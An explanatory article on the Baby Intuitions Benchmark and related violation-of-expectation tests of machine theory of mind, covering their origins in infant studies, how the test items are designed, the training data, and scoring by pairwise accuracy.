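# Theory-of-mind benchmarks based on plausible and implausible behaviour: pairwise accuracy and behavioural-cloning baselines

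## What do these benchmarks ask a model to do?

Theory-of-mind benchmarks test whether a model can make sense of other agents. One family uses no verbal questions or answers. These benchmarks show a model how an agent behaves, then two possible continuations, and test which one the model rates as more surprising. The main example is the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), which researchers at New York University adapted from experiments with infants and released in 2021.

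In one BIB item, the viewer looks down on a grid with a few plain shapes. One shape, the agent, moves by itself. Two others, A and B, are objects it can go to. Eight short videos show the agent starting from the same spot and going to A, which is in roughly the same place each time. Then A and B switch places, and a ninth video comes in two versions. In one, the agent takes a new route to A, and in the other it takes the old route to A's old place, where B is now.

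*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) treats the trip to B as the surprising one. Eight trips to A suggest that the agent prefers A, so it should go to A wherever A is. A viewer who tracked only movements would find the trip to A more surprising, because the trip to B repeats the earlier movements almost exactly. The model gives each version a surprise score, which measures how far the video departed from the model's predictions, and doesn't have to explain its reasons. It gets the item right when the trip to B gets the higher score.

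An episode consists of nine videos. The first eight are familiarization trials and the ninth is the test trial. The trip to A is the expected outcome, and the trip to B is the unexpected outcome.

### Which part of theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it. An onlooker concludes that the person is hungry and wants something to eat, though neither state is visible. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts mental states into seven categories: intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts, beliefs and the understanding of non-literal communication. BIB involves the first two. Its items concern what an agent is trying to reach,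 which object it prefers, and whether it takes a sensible route or a necessary intermediate step to get there.

The classic test of theory of mind lies outside that range. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the toy to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child has to distinguish where the toy is from where Sally thinks it is. According to Mao and colleagues, children begin to understand false beliefs at about three or four, but the ability does not become fully stable until five or six.

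BIB has no false-belief items. In a footnote, Gandhi and colleagues restrict the benchmark to reasoning about intentions, as opposed to perceptions or beliefs, and describe a benchmark for perceptions and beliefs as a natural extension. The grid is also fully observable, so no item depends on the agent being wrong about where an object is. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) also leave false belief out of their benchmark, *AGENT*, on the ground that children understand goals and efficient action before they can pass false-belief tasks, and that the later ability builds on the earlier one. That is a reasonable place to start testing machines, but it means that "theory of mind" covers much less when applied to a BIB score than it usually does.

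### What infants' looking times can show

Infants cannot say what surprised them, so psychologists time how long they look. This method is called violation of expectation, and researchers use it to infer what an observer expected from how surprising the observer finds an outcome. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace it to a 1985 experiment on hidden objects. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until their interest fell. The experimenters then put a box in its way. Infants looked longer when the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished, than when it stopped at the box. Few infants in such studies make a surprised face. "Surprise" in this literature means only that the infant has detected a violation, which makes the word easier to apply to a machine.

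Ten years later, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used the method to study how infants understand action. Their 12-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to join a large circle. After enough repetitions, the barrier disappeared and the infants saw two new films. In one, the small circle went straight to the large one. In the other, it jumped as before, although nothing was in its way. The infants looked longer at the jump. If they had only been bored with what was familiar, they would have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new and they had already seen the jump many times.

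Infants might simply like watching jumps, which could also explain the finding. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes a control condition that addresses this. Other infants first saw the same jump, but with the barrier behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. When they then saw the same two test films, they showed no preference for the jump. Infants formed an expectation only when the jump had made sense as a way of getting somewhere.

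The BIB item with A and B is based on a different experiment, which the psychologist Woodward published in 1998. Infants between five and nine months old watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, for example a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. They did so even though left was the familiar direction, so they had apparently linked the reach to the ball rather than to the place.

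This result is more open to dispute than the jumping-circle result. The reach for the bear repeated an old movement but ended on a new object, and Margoni and colleagues acknowledge that infants might have noticed only that the object had changed. Later controls are evidence against this explanation. When the bear was absent during the first phase, or the person reaching could not see it, infants looked equally long at the two test events, even though the bear was just as new a target. In these controls, reaching for the ball showed no preference because the person could see no alternative. Woodward had also replaced the arm with an inanimate object of about the same size, and nine-month-olds no longer showed the pattern.

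The original researchers' views on how much mind infants attribute to the circle or the hand have changed. The 1995 paper argued that infants take the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for interpreting something by way of its beliefs and desires. Csibra, one of its authors, later argued that infants check only whether the movement is an efficient way to reach the end state in those physical surroundings, without considering beliefs or desires. He adds that Woodward's experiment does not establish that infants see the reach as something done in order to get the toy, because they may only be telling one end state from another. If this simpler account is right about infants, a model could answer at least the efficiency items correctly without representing anything mental.

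### Why the unexpected outcome looks familiar

In both the drawbridge and the jumping circle experiments, the outcome that should surprise the infant is also the one that looks most like what the infant has just seen. Infants look longer at new sights as well as at unexpected events, so if the unexpected event also looked newer, longer looking could have either cause. Because the unexpected event looks more familiar instead, novelty cannot explain longer looking at it.

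Visual novelty is a large enough effect to need this precaution. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months and calculated two differences:

- The expectation effect is looking time at the unexpected outcome minus looking time at the expected one. It averaged 2.1 seconds.
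- The novelty effect is looking time at the expected outcome, which is visually new, minus looking time at the last trial before the test. It averaged 1.7 seconds.

The standardised effects were 0.29 and 0.24, which did not differ significantly. The novelty effect was larger in studies that had repeated the first event until infants lost interest, but the expectation effect was not. The expectation effect was smaller in older infants, while the novelty effect did not change with age. This is decent evidence that longer looking at unexpected events is more than a response to new pictures. The size of the expectation effect is less certain, because one of two statistical checks suggested some publication bias. Paulus (2022) goes much further, arguing that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant research should abandon it.

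A machine benchmark can use the device without settling that dispute. BIB's unexpected outcomes usually resemble the familiarization trials, so a model that predicts more of the same movement will wrongly rate the expected outcome as more surprising. Gandhi and colleagues count this as an advantage over ordinary measures of predictive accuracy. Because a particular shortcut leads to the wrong answer, a model's mistakes give some indication of how it went wrong.

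### From infant laboratories to machine benchmarks

Tests of intuitive physics came first. In *IntPhys 2019*, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) have a system score each video for plausibility, then compare its scores for possible and impossible events. In one set of four videos, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two. Two of the videos are possible (one object stays one, two stay two) and two are impossible (one becomes two, or two become one). Across the set, the possible and impossible videos contain exactly the same frames, so a system can tell them apart only by the order of the frames.

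The training videos for IntPhys contain no impossible events, so a system cannot learn to recognise them from labelled examples. If it has learned how objects behave, it should predict new possible events fairly well and make large errors on impossible ones. ADEPT, a physics project that Smith and colleagues published in 2019, follows the same rule. BIB adopted it too, and its background training, the episodes a model can learn from before the test, includes only expected outcomes. Riochet and colleagues caution that their surprise test examines understanding through a system's prediction errors and does not show whether the system can use that understanding. They compare it to unit testing in software, where a component can pass its own checks and the whole program can still fail. The same limitation applies to BIB.

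DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, provided money and a common goal. Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) proposed building systems that learn about objects, agents and places as a child does, and testing them on the milestones that developmental psychologists had mapped for children from birth to 18 months. IntPhys, which Riochet and colleagues present as the programme's first evaluation, covered objects. BIB and AGENT covered agents. Both were funded by the programme, drew on the Woodward and Gergely experiments, and appeared within days of each other in February 2021. AGENT uses three-dimensional animations and checks its answers against ratings by adults. Each paper discusses the other benchmark and describes the two as complementary. The format is still used for physics, and *IntPhys 2* (2025) applies it to more complex virtual scenes.

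### Two ways to form an expectation about an agent

To compute a surprise score, a model must first predict what the agent will do, and models can do this in very different ways. Behavioural cloning learns to predict an agent's next action from recorded pairs of a state (what the scene looks like at some moment) and an action (the move the agent made then). Supervised learning adjusts a function, usually a neural network, until the action it predicts for each state is close to the recorded one. At test time, the surprise score comes from the same comparison, so an action further from the predicted one gets a higher score. This procedure does not specify the agent's goals. A network may come to encode something like a goal if that helps it predict, but the training does not require it to.

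Inverse planning starts from the goal. Planning takes a goal and works out actions that would achieve it; inverse planning takes the observed actions and asks which goals would make them a sensible plan. In its Bayesian form the calculation is

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with this goal would act as observed, and it comes from a model of how agents plan. The second is the prior, or how likely the goal seemed beforehand. After inferring a goal, the model plans a route to it in the new scene and compares that route with what the agent does.

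A method that learns from examples needs enough of the right ones. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate by the cognitive scientist Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict agents from their past behaviour, needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. That is equivalent to about 175,000 labelled demonstrations for each day of the infant's life. Inverse planning can work from a handful of observations, but only because its designers supply an account of how agents choose. That account usually assumes near-rational agents, but Mao and colleagues point out that real agents have limited information, time and cognitive capacity.

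In the episode with A and B, if an agent with no preference picked either object with equal probability, it would choose A eight times running with a probability of 1 in 256, so indifference is a poor explanation. But "the agent wants A" and "the agent wants to be in that part of the grid" predict the eight familiarization trials about equally well, because A was always in roughly the same place. The choice between them therefore depends on the prior in the formula. Woodward's infants seem to have come to the laboratory already inclined to treat objects as goals. A model has to get that inclination from its designers or from its training data.

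## How is a test item built, and which shortcuts does it block?

Every BIB item is a pair of versions, and what it can test depends on how they differ. In the pair with objects A and B, only the agent's choice differs. Other BIB pairs keep the agent's behaviour the same and change the barriers, the agent itself, or the earlier familiarization trials. If a model's predictions don't depend on what changed, both versions get the same surprise score and the model does no better than chance.

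Gandhi and colleagues sort the items into five tasks: preference, multi-agent, inaccessible goal, efficiency and instrumental action. Efficiency and instrumental action have three subtests each, which makes nine scores. Six of these come from pairs that compare an expected outcome with an unexpected one. In the other three (multi-agent, inaccessible goal and the irrational-agent subtest of efficiency), one outcome in each pair should raise no expectation, or only a weak one.

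### Expected against unexpected outcomes

In the preference task, the one with A and B, the designers build the test trial by taking the two object positions from one of the eight familiarization trials and swapping the objects, so the trip to B can retrace an earlier route exactly. The rule "the agent goes back to where it went before" fails here because it makes the trip to A look surprising. The rule "the agent goes to the nearer object" should be right on about half of the pairs, no better than guessing, because the designers controlled the distances so that preferred objects were not consistently nearer or farther away.

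The efficiency task follows the jumping-circle experiment. During familiarization, the agent takes an efficient path around a fixed black barrier to a single object. In the path-control subtest, the test trial repeats one of those scenes with the barrier removed or moved. The expected outcome is an efficient path through the new layout, and the unexpected outcome is the old path, which is now a detour. As in the preference task, a model that predicts the agent will repeat its earlier movement rates the unexpected outcome as more likely.

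The first draft by Gandhi and colleagues described only removing the barrier, but moving it is a useful addition. If the barrier always vanished, a model could pass by treating every straight path as normal and every curved path as odd. When the barrier has only moved, the efficient path still has to curve, so this shortcut fails.

A detour also takes longer, so a model might rate longer trips as more surprising. The time-control subtest removes this cue by starting the object nearer to the agent in the unexpected version, so that the roundabout path takes the same time as the efficient path in the expected version. But a model can answer the pairs in both subtests without using the familiarization trials, because there is only one object to go to and the model can work out the shortest path to it from the test scene alone.

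Instrumental actions are steps that an agent takes only because they lead to something else. Gandhi and colleagues cite an experiment by Sommerville and Woodward (2005), in which 12-month-olds understood that a person was pulling a cloth to get the object lying on it. In BIB's version, a green barrier keeps the agent from the goal object during familiarization. The agent fetches a triangular key and puts it in a lock, the barrier disappears, and the agent goes to the object. The three subtests then vary the barrier:

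- **No barrier.** The green barrier is absent. The agent goes straight to the object (expected) or to the key (unexpected).
- **Inconsequential barrier.** The green barrier is present but doesn't stand between the agent and the object. The two outcomes are the same as with no barrier.
- **Blocking barrier.** The agent goes to the key in both versions. In the expected one the green barrier blocks the object, and in the unexpected one it does not.

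According to the first draft of the paper, there are three kinds of test trial (no barrier, an inconsequential barrier and a blocking barrier) because each shortcut fails on at least one of them. A model might follow the rule "first the key, then the object", which describes all eight familiarization trials but fails when there is no barrier or the barrier is inconsequential. A slightly better rule, "get the key whenever there is a green barrier", still fails on the inconsequential barrier. The rule "go straight to the object" fails only on the blocking barrier, where it makes both trips to the key equally surprising.

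So a model that has learned nothing about keys can score well on two of the three subtests, as *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) also points out. Only the blocking-barrier pairs require a model to connect the key with the barrier, and an average over the three subtests can hide a failure on them.

### Pairs where one side should raise no expectation

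An observer who sees one person choose a ball over a bear eight times learns something about that person's preferences but very little about anyone else's. Infants seem to make this distinction. Gandhi and colleagues cite a study by Buresh and Woodward (2007) in which infants of 9 and 13 months looked longer when an actor reached for the toy that the actor had not preferred. When a different actor appeared at test, the infants showed no expectation either way.

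The multi-agent task turns this into four outcomes. During familiarization, one agent chooses the same object every time, while both objects appear in widely varying places. Location therefore can't stand in for the object, as it can in the preference task. In the test trial, either the familiar agent or a new one goes to one of the two objects. BIB pairs the outcomes by destination:

| Where the agent goes | Familiar agent | New agent | Which should get the higher surprise score |
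|---|---|---|---|
| The familiar agent's preferred object | Expected | No expectation | New agent |
| The other object | Unexpected | No expectation | Familiar agent |

Both versions of a pair end at the same kind of object, but a different agent goes there in each. A model will give the two versions the same score if it has learned no preference, or if it has learned the preference but applies it to every agent. A result at chance could therefore come from either failure. The pairing also guards against the rule "any new agent is surprising". This rule gives the right answer when the agent goes to the preferred object and the wrong answer when it goes to the other one, so it scores at chance if both kinds of pair are equally common.

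In the inaccessible-goal task, familiarization again shows an agent choosing one object over another in varied places. In both versions of the test trial, the agent goes to the object it had not preferred. In one version, black barriers completely enclose the preferred object, so the agent's choice should cause little or no surprise. In the other version, both objects are within reach, so the choice is unexpected. Comparing the two versions detects models that use the rule "the agent always goes for its favourite", because they would find both versions surprising.

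The paper's first draft labels the blocked version "expected", while the text of the final version labels it "no expectation". The weaker label is safer because, when they wrote the draft, Gandhi and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether infants expect an agent to settle for its second choice instead of staying where it is.

This task doesn't block the shortcut of predicting that the agent will go to the nearest object it can reach, which requires learning nothing about preferences. In the blocked version, this prediction is always right because only one object is reachable. In the open version, it is wrong whenever the preferred object is nearer, which should happen about half the time, and the model then answers the pair correctly. In the other half, the prediction is right in both versions, so the model has to guess. Such a model would get roughly 75% of the pairs right using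 only information about walls and distances.

The calculation assumes that the objects' positions match in the two versions. They did not match in an older form of the task, and Gandhi and colleagues later corrected this.

The irrational-agent subtest of efficiency varies the familiarization instead of the test trial. In one version, the agent first takes detours around a barrier, while in the other it follows the same paths with nothing in the way. Both versions then show the agent taking an inefficient path to its object, which should be surprising only if the agent had been efficient before. This corresponds to the infant studies in which the circle had jumped for no reason from the start. It is also the only efficiency subtest that a model must fail if it ignores familiarization, because the test trials are the same in both versions.

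Copying the old path does not help a model here, because both agents had followed the same paths. The barrier that one agent sensibly detoured around during familiarization is gone by the test, whereas the other agent never had a barrier in its way. A model whose surprise score rose whenever a barrier disappeared could still pass this subtest without detecting how efficient either agent was.

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe BIB's pairs as having either the same familiarization and different test trials, or different familiarization and the same test trials. The irrational-agent pairs are of the second type.

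In all these pairs, "no expectation" describes what a sensible viewer would think, but the benchmark only checks which version gets the higher surprise score. A model could give the new agent's choice a high score and still be marked correct, as long as it scores the familiar agent's change of mind higher. The format forces this simplification, which Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) also adopted in a successor to BIB, *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*. In one of their tasks, an agent's movement could be imitation of a companion or an efficient trip to an object, so neither outcome is clearly wrong. They label the less expected outcome "unexpected" to keep the format the same across tasks.

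### Generating the episodes

A neural network needs thousands of examples, far more than the few films that infant laboratories make by hand, so BIB uses a program to place agents, objects and barriers randomly on a 10-by-10 grid. Agents move along rows, columns or diagonals. The BIB paper reports 1,000 episodes for each of the five tasks, each with both outcomes, giving 2,000 videos per task. Random placement also stops a model from learning a handful of fixed layouts.

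The released files don't quite match the round numbers. Bortoletto and colleagues list the contents of version 1.1 of the evaluation set:

| Task or subtest | Number |
|---|---|
| Preference | 1,000 |
| Multi-agent | 1,000 |
| Inaccessible goal | 1,111 |
| Efficiency: path control | 1,500 |
| Efficiency: time control | 1,000 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 1,000 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 999 |
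| Instrumental: inconsequential barrier | 330 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 327 |

These numbers are labelled as videos, but several are odd, so they are presumably counts of pairs. The blocking-barrier subtest is the hardest of the instrumental subtests to pass by a simple rule, but it is also the smallest, so its scores will vary more by chance than those of the others.

One evaluation set uses shapes that also appear in the background training, and the other uses new shapes for both agents and objects. A model that learned about particular shapes rather than the roles they play should do worse on the second set. Every task except instrumental action also has 3D versions of the same scenes, seen at an angle instead of from directly above. These are harder to perceive but require the same reasoning.

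Each video has a scene description file that gives, for every frame, the position and extent of the walls and the position, size, shape and colour of the agent, the objects, the key and the lock. BIB's own Video-RNN baseline works from the image frames and has to identify the shapes itself. Bortoletto and colleagues build their network's input from the file, where the shapes are already identified. Both approaches are allowed, but the second leaves out a large part of the visual problem.

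### What the background training contains

Before the test, a model can learn from 28,000 background episodes across four training tasks. These episodes have the same format as the evaluation, but their ninth trial only continues the pattern of the first eight.

The single-object task has 10,000 episodes. An agent travels to one object, which may be anywhere on the grid, and goes around barriers when necessary. A model can learn how agents start and finish a trial, how they move, and that walls stop them. No episode has an agent choose between two objects, and the barriers do not change between familiarization and test.

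The no-navigation preference task also has 10,000 episodes. Two objects lie so close to the agent that it barely has to move, and it picks the same one every time. The objects change places from trial to trial, so these episodes contain evidence that agents follow objects and not locations.

In the 4,000 episodes of the single-object multiple-agent task, one agent goes to a single nearby object until another agent takes its place. The replacement might arrive in the fourth trial and stay to the end. A model can learn that the agent may change, but it can't learn that two agents may want different things because there is only one object.

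The agent-blocked instrumental task has another 4,000 episodes. In these, the green barrier encloses the agent, which has to use the key and lock to get out. In the evaluation, the barrier is around the object, somewhere harmless, or absent.

| Evaluation task | Closest background training | What is new at evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | No-navigation preference (10,000 episodes) | The objects are farther away, and they swap places only at test |
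| Multi-agent | Single-object multiple-agent (4,000) | There are two objects, and the new agent first appears in the test trial |
| Inaccessible goal | No direct counterpart; walls appear in the single-object task and choices in the preference task | Walls enclose the preferred object |
| Efficiency | Single-object (10,000) | The barrier moves or disappears before the test trial, and some agents are inefficient |
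| Instrumental action | Agent-blocked instrumental (4,000) | The barrier surrounds the object, blocks nothing or is absent |

Gandhi and colleagues note that only the preference episodes in the training set require a model to use the familiarization trials. In the other 18,000 episodes, the scene in the test trial is enough to predict what the agent will do, so a network loses no accuracy by ignoring the first eight trials. The training set also lacks irrational agents. The paper describes the training behaviour as coming from "a reliable expert", and none of the four tasks includes an agent that wanders. A model therefore has to infer from eight trials that an agent is inefficient, having seen no such agent in training.

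### Why there are no unexpected outcomes in training

All 28,000 training episodes end with plausible behaviour, for the same reason as in the intuitive-physics benchmarks. A network trained on labelled violations could learn to recognise the particular ones in BIB, such as a curved path across an empty grid, without predicting anything about agents.

Gandhi and colleagues describe the background episodes as a generous stand-in for the short familiarization that infants get in the laboratory. The episodes are meant to ensure that a model is not surprised merely by the look of the grid or the way things move on it. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark follows the same rule, add that infants' everyday experience also consists of expected events. That seems broadly right for physics, since nobody has seen a solid object vanish, but it is less convincing for agents. By the age of one, an infant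 will have often seen people change their minds, forget things and take indirect routes.

Because of this rule, training never corrects a model that learns a wrong shortcut that fits every training episode. For example, "first the key, then the object" is right in all 4,000 agent-blocked episodes, because the agent always needs the key. Only the evaluation can show that a model has learned this shortcut.

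### Combining skills that training keeps apart

The gaps between training and evaluation are deliberate. To answer a preference item, a model needs to know how agents travel, which it can learn from the single-object task, and that agents stick to a preferred object, which it can learn from the no-navigation task. No training episode combines the two, because a model might then pass by matching the test item to an episode it had already seen. Gandhi and colleagues want to test whether a model's knowledge is abstract enough to apply in a new situation, and they use one fixed training-evaluation split so that every model faces the same gap.

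Bortoletto and colleagues tested how much combining the four tasks matters by training their network on every possible subset of them. The effect was clearest on multi-agent pairs, where the network got 51.5% right after training on the multiple-agent episodes alone, 49.9% after the preference episodes alone, and 80.4% after both. The researchers suggest that a network trained only on multiple-agent episodes doesn't learn how agents navigate, because the object in those episodes is always close by.

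But adding training tasks did not always help. Accuracy fell back to 51.4% when the instrumental episodes were added to those two tasks, and was 74.9% with all four tasks. On the preference items, the network did not exceed 50% with any subset of the tasks. For this network at least, having the separate skills in the training data was necessary for the multi-agent items, but did not ensure that the network would combine them.

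BIB allows designers to build prior knowledge into a model or pretrain it on other data. Infants come to the laboratory with months of experience and perhaps some innate knowledge, and Gandhi and colleagues did not want to hold machines to a stricter standard. In the first draft, they also write that the background training is not meant to be sufficient for learning a genuine, abstract representation of agents. A network that fails after background training alone has therefore failed under harder conditions than the benchmark requires.

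The draft says only that additional training data should be "out-of-distribution", meaning different in kind from the evaluation episodes, and does not specify how different. A researcher could add episodes in which agents cross the whole grid to reach a preferred object. These would differ from the test items in their details, but a model trained on them would no longer have to work out how to combine navigation with preference, because the added episodes would already contain examples of the combination.

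## What does pairwise accuracy measure?

A test trial lasts many steps, and a model's prediction can be wrong by a different amount at each one. BIB turns these errors into one percentage per task in four stages:

1. At each step, the model predicts the agent's next action or the next video frame. The evaluation program squares the difference between the prediction and what happened.
2. The largest squared error in the trial becomes the trial's surprise score.
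3. The program compares the two scores in a pair. The model gets the pair right if the unexpected outcome has the higher score.
4. The share of pairs that the model gets right is its pairwise accuracy on the task.

For N pairs, the formula is

pairwise accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[unexpected score > expected score]

where the term after the summation sign is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model that guesses gets 50% on average. Gandhi and colleagues call the result relative accuracy, and the name "pairwise accuracy" comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. *X-VoE* (2023), a physics benchmark, applies the same formula but adds up the errors over the whole video instead of taking the largest.

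Here are invented scores for five pairs, using first the largest error in each trial and then the mean error:

| Pair | Expected, largest | Unexpected, largest | Expected, mean | Unexpected, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Scored by the largest error in each trial, the model gets pairs 1, 2 and 5 right, for an accuracy of 60%. Scored by the mean error, it also gets pair 4 right, which raises accuracy to 80%. Suppose the trials in pair 4 have five steps each. In the expected trial the errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, because the model mistimed a single turn. In the unexpected trial they are 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, because the agent spent three steps going somewhere the model had not predicted. The expected trial has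 the higher maximum error (0.9 against 0.6) but the lower mean error (0.26 against 0.4), so the model gets the pair right only when trials are scored by the mean.

### Sets with more than two videos

AGENT's formula also covers cases where several surprising and several expected videos share the same familiarization. Shu and colleagues compare every surprising video in the set with every expected one:

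accuracy = 1/(N₊ × N₋) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[rᵢ⁺ > rⱼ⁻]

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of surprising and expected videos, and r⁺ and r⁻ are their surprise ratings. The result is the probability that a surprising video drawn at random from the set has a higher rating than an expected video drawn at random. This probability is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC.

Suppose the surprising videos get ratings of 0.9 and 0.3, and the expected ones get 0.4 and 0.2. Three of the four comparisons are correct, so the accuracy is 75%. Shu and colleagues say their metric follows IntPhys, but in IntPhys, Riochet and colleagues compare the total ratings for each kind of video within a set. Here the totals are 1.2 for the surprising videos and 0.6 for the expected ones, so the model would get full credit. The two methods give the same result on AGENT's published test set, which consists of 480 pairs with one video of each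 kind. For these pairs, AGENT's formula for a set is also the same as BIB's formula for a pair.

### The largest error or the mean

Riochet and colleagues score a video by its least plausible frame because an impossible event may occupy only a few frames, and the evaluator does not know in advance which ones. Gandhi and colleagues chose the largest error because the alternatives they tried, such as the mean, consistently gave their baselines lower scores. This choice slightly favours the baselines, since they used the test results to help choose the scoring method.

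The choice does not suit every model. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, applied a video transformer to BIB, a network that relates the frames of a video to one another through attention. They got higher scores with the mean. In an appendix, Bortoletto and colleagues report both measures for that model and for their own network, IRENE. The table gives their results for five of BIB's nine tasks and subtests:

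| Task or subtest | Video transformer, largest | Video transformer, mean | IRENE, largest | IRENE, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 80.8 | 82.1 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 49.1 | 74.9 | 63.6 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.5 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 34.1 | 29.5 | 85.7 | 81.2 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 64.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 99.4 |

Switching to the mean raises both networks' scores by about 16 to 18 points on the blocking-barrier task and lowers IRENE's by 11 points on the multi-agent task. It also reverses the networks' ranking on the inaccessible-goal task, one of three on which Bortoletto and colleagues report a new best result. One of their main claims therefore depends on a scoring choice that has no strong justification.

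*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) compares mean and largest prediction error on physics videos. It tests V-JEPA, a network that predicts abstract features of upcoming frames instead of their pixels. For matched pairs, the mean error separated impossible from possible videos better, with t-statistics (average differences relative to how much they vary) of 9.7 to 12.2, against 6.8 to 8.9 for the largest error. For videos judged one at a time, the largest error was better, at 4.3 to 8.4 against 2.7 to 3.1.

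Their explanation is that a complicated scene raises the error throughout a video. In a matched pair this extra error affects both videos and cancels out, but in a single video it remains, so it helps to look only at the most surprising moment. By that reasoning, BIB should use the mean because it compares pairs. But two BIB trials often show routes with different turns and lengths, so the ordinary difficulty of predicting them doesn't cancel as neatly as in IntPhys. It seems safest to report both measures, as Bortoletto and colleagues do.

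### When a score differs from guessing

A model that guesses at random will rarely get exactly half the pairs right. With N independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5/N), which is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 pairs. About 95% of such models would score within two standard errors of 50%, which for 1,000 pairs is between roughly 47% and 53%.

BC-RNN, one of BIB's two behavioural-cloning baselines, got 48.3% on the preference task, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The other, BC-MLP, got 26.3%, which is 15 standard errors below 50% and too low to be the result of guessing. It gave a higher surprise score to the trip to the preferred object in almost three-quarters of the pairs, so reversing all its answers would give 73.7%. The model had picked up some information from the familiarization trials but used it in the wrong direction.

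Smaller subtests need a wider margin. With 327 blocking-barrier pairs, the standard error is 2.8 points, so guessing would usually score between roughly 44% and 56%. BC-RNN's 56.8% is just outside that range, while BC-MLP's 47.1% is well inside it. All these margins assume that the pairs are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if several pairs reuse an episode.

The error margins in papers often measure how much a score varies between training runs, rather than between sets of test pairs. Bortoletto and colleagues trained their models three times and give margins such as 85.8 ± 0.0 for IRENE on the inaccessible-goal task, so the score barely changed between runs on the same pairs. A new set of 1,111 pairs could easily move it by a point, which is more than the 0.3 points separating IRENE from the video transformer. The researchers report that this difference was significant in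 t-tests. If those tests compared repeated runs, they show that the gap persists when the models are retrained, but it could still reverse on a new set of pairs.

### Why ignoring the relevant cue gives about 50%

Both versions in the irrational-agent subtest share a test trial, so a model that ignored familiarization would give them identical scores. Under a literal reading of the formula, every tie counts as wrong, and the model would get 0% unless the evaluator counted ties as half right or broke them at random.

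Exact ties are probably rare for neural networks, though. Even if a network has learned nothing useful from the familiarization, changing the familiarization slightly changes the network's internal values and therefore its surprise score. If these changes are unrelated to the right answer, each version gets the higher score about half the time. Video-RNN's 50.1% on this subtest is what one would expect from such a model.

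A model that follows a consistent rule can also score 50%. For example, a model that always predicts the agent will go to the nearer object is right in about half of the preference trials. An evaluator could distinguish it from a model that guesses by splitting the pairs by whether the preferred object is nearer. The guessing model would score about 50% in both groups, whereas the rule-following model would score close to 100% when the preferred object is nearer and close to 0% when it is farther away.

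The 50% baseline is also worth checking. Garrido and colleagues tested 20 untrained networks, with random weights, on the same physics videos as their trained ones. The untrained networks scored 51% to 52% on IntPhys, but averaged 58.4% on the items about supported objects in the GRASP benchmark. The possible and impossible videos in those items must therefore have differed in some way that can be detected without knowledge of physics. A trained model's score of 58% on them would not be evidence that it had learned physics. The same check on BIB would take little compute, and would be particularly useful for pairs in which the agent takes different routes in the two versions.

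### Order without size

Pairwise accuracy uses only the order of the two scores in each pair. In the invented example, the model gets the same credit for pair 1, with scores of 0.20 and 0.80, as for pair 2, with scores of 0.10 and 0.12. Doubling or squaring every score would not change the result.

Counting correct pairs puts models on one scale even when their errors are in different units. Video-RNN's errors are in pixels and BC-MLP's are in movements, so comparing the sizes of those errors would not make sense. Riochet and colleagues make a related point about raw pixel error, which depends on image resolution and can penalise a model for getting a colour wrong when it predicted the object's position well.

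Pairwise accuracy can be high even when the difference within each pair is very small. Garrido and colleagues report that V-JEPA ordered 98% of the IntPhys pairs correctly. In the object-permanence videos, its mean surprise was about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones. The average difference within a pair was only 0.0078, about half the standard deviation of surprise across the possible videos. V-JEPA's surprise was reliably higher for the impossible video in a pair, but its surprise at a single video would be weak evidence of whether that video was possible.

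Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the trials to which it gives an 80% chance of being normal, about 80% are normal. The Bayesian model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gives each trial a plausibility between 0 and 1, but its score on BIB's measure is the same whether it gives the normal trial 0.99 and the other 0.98, or the normal trial 0.99 and the other 0.01.

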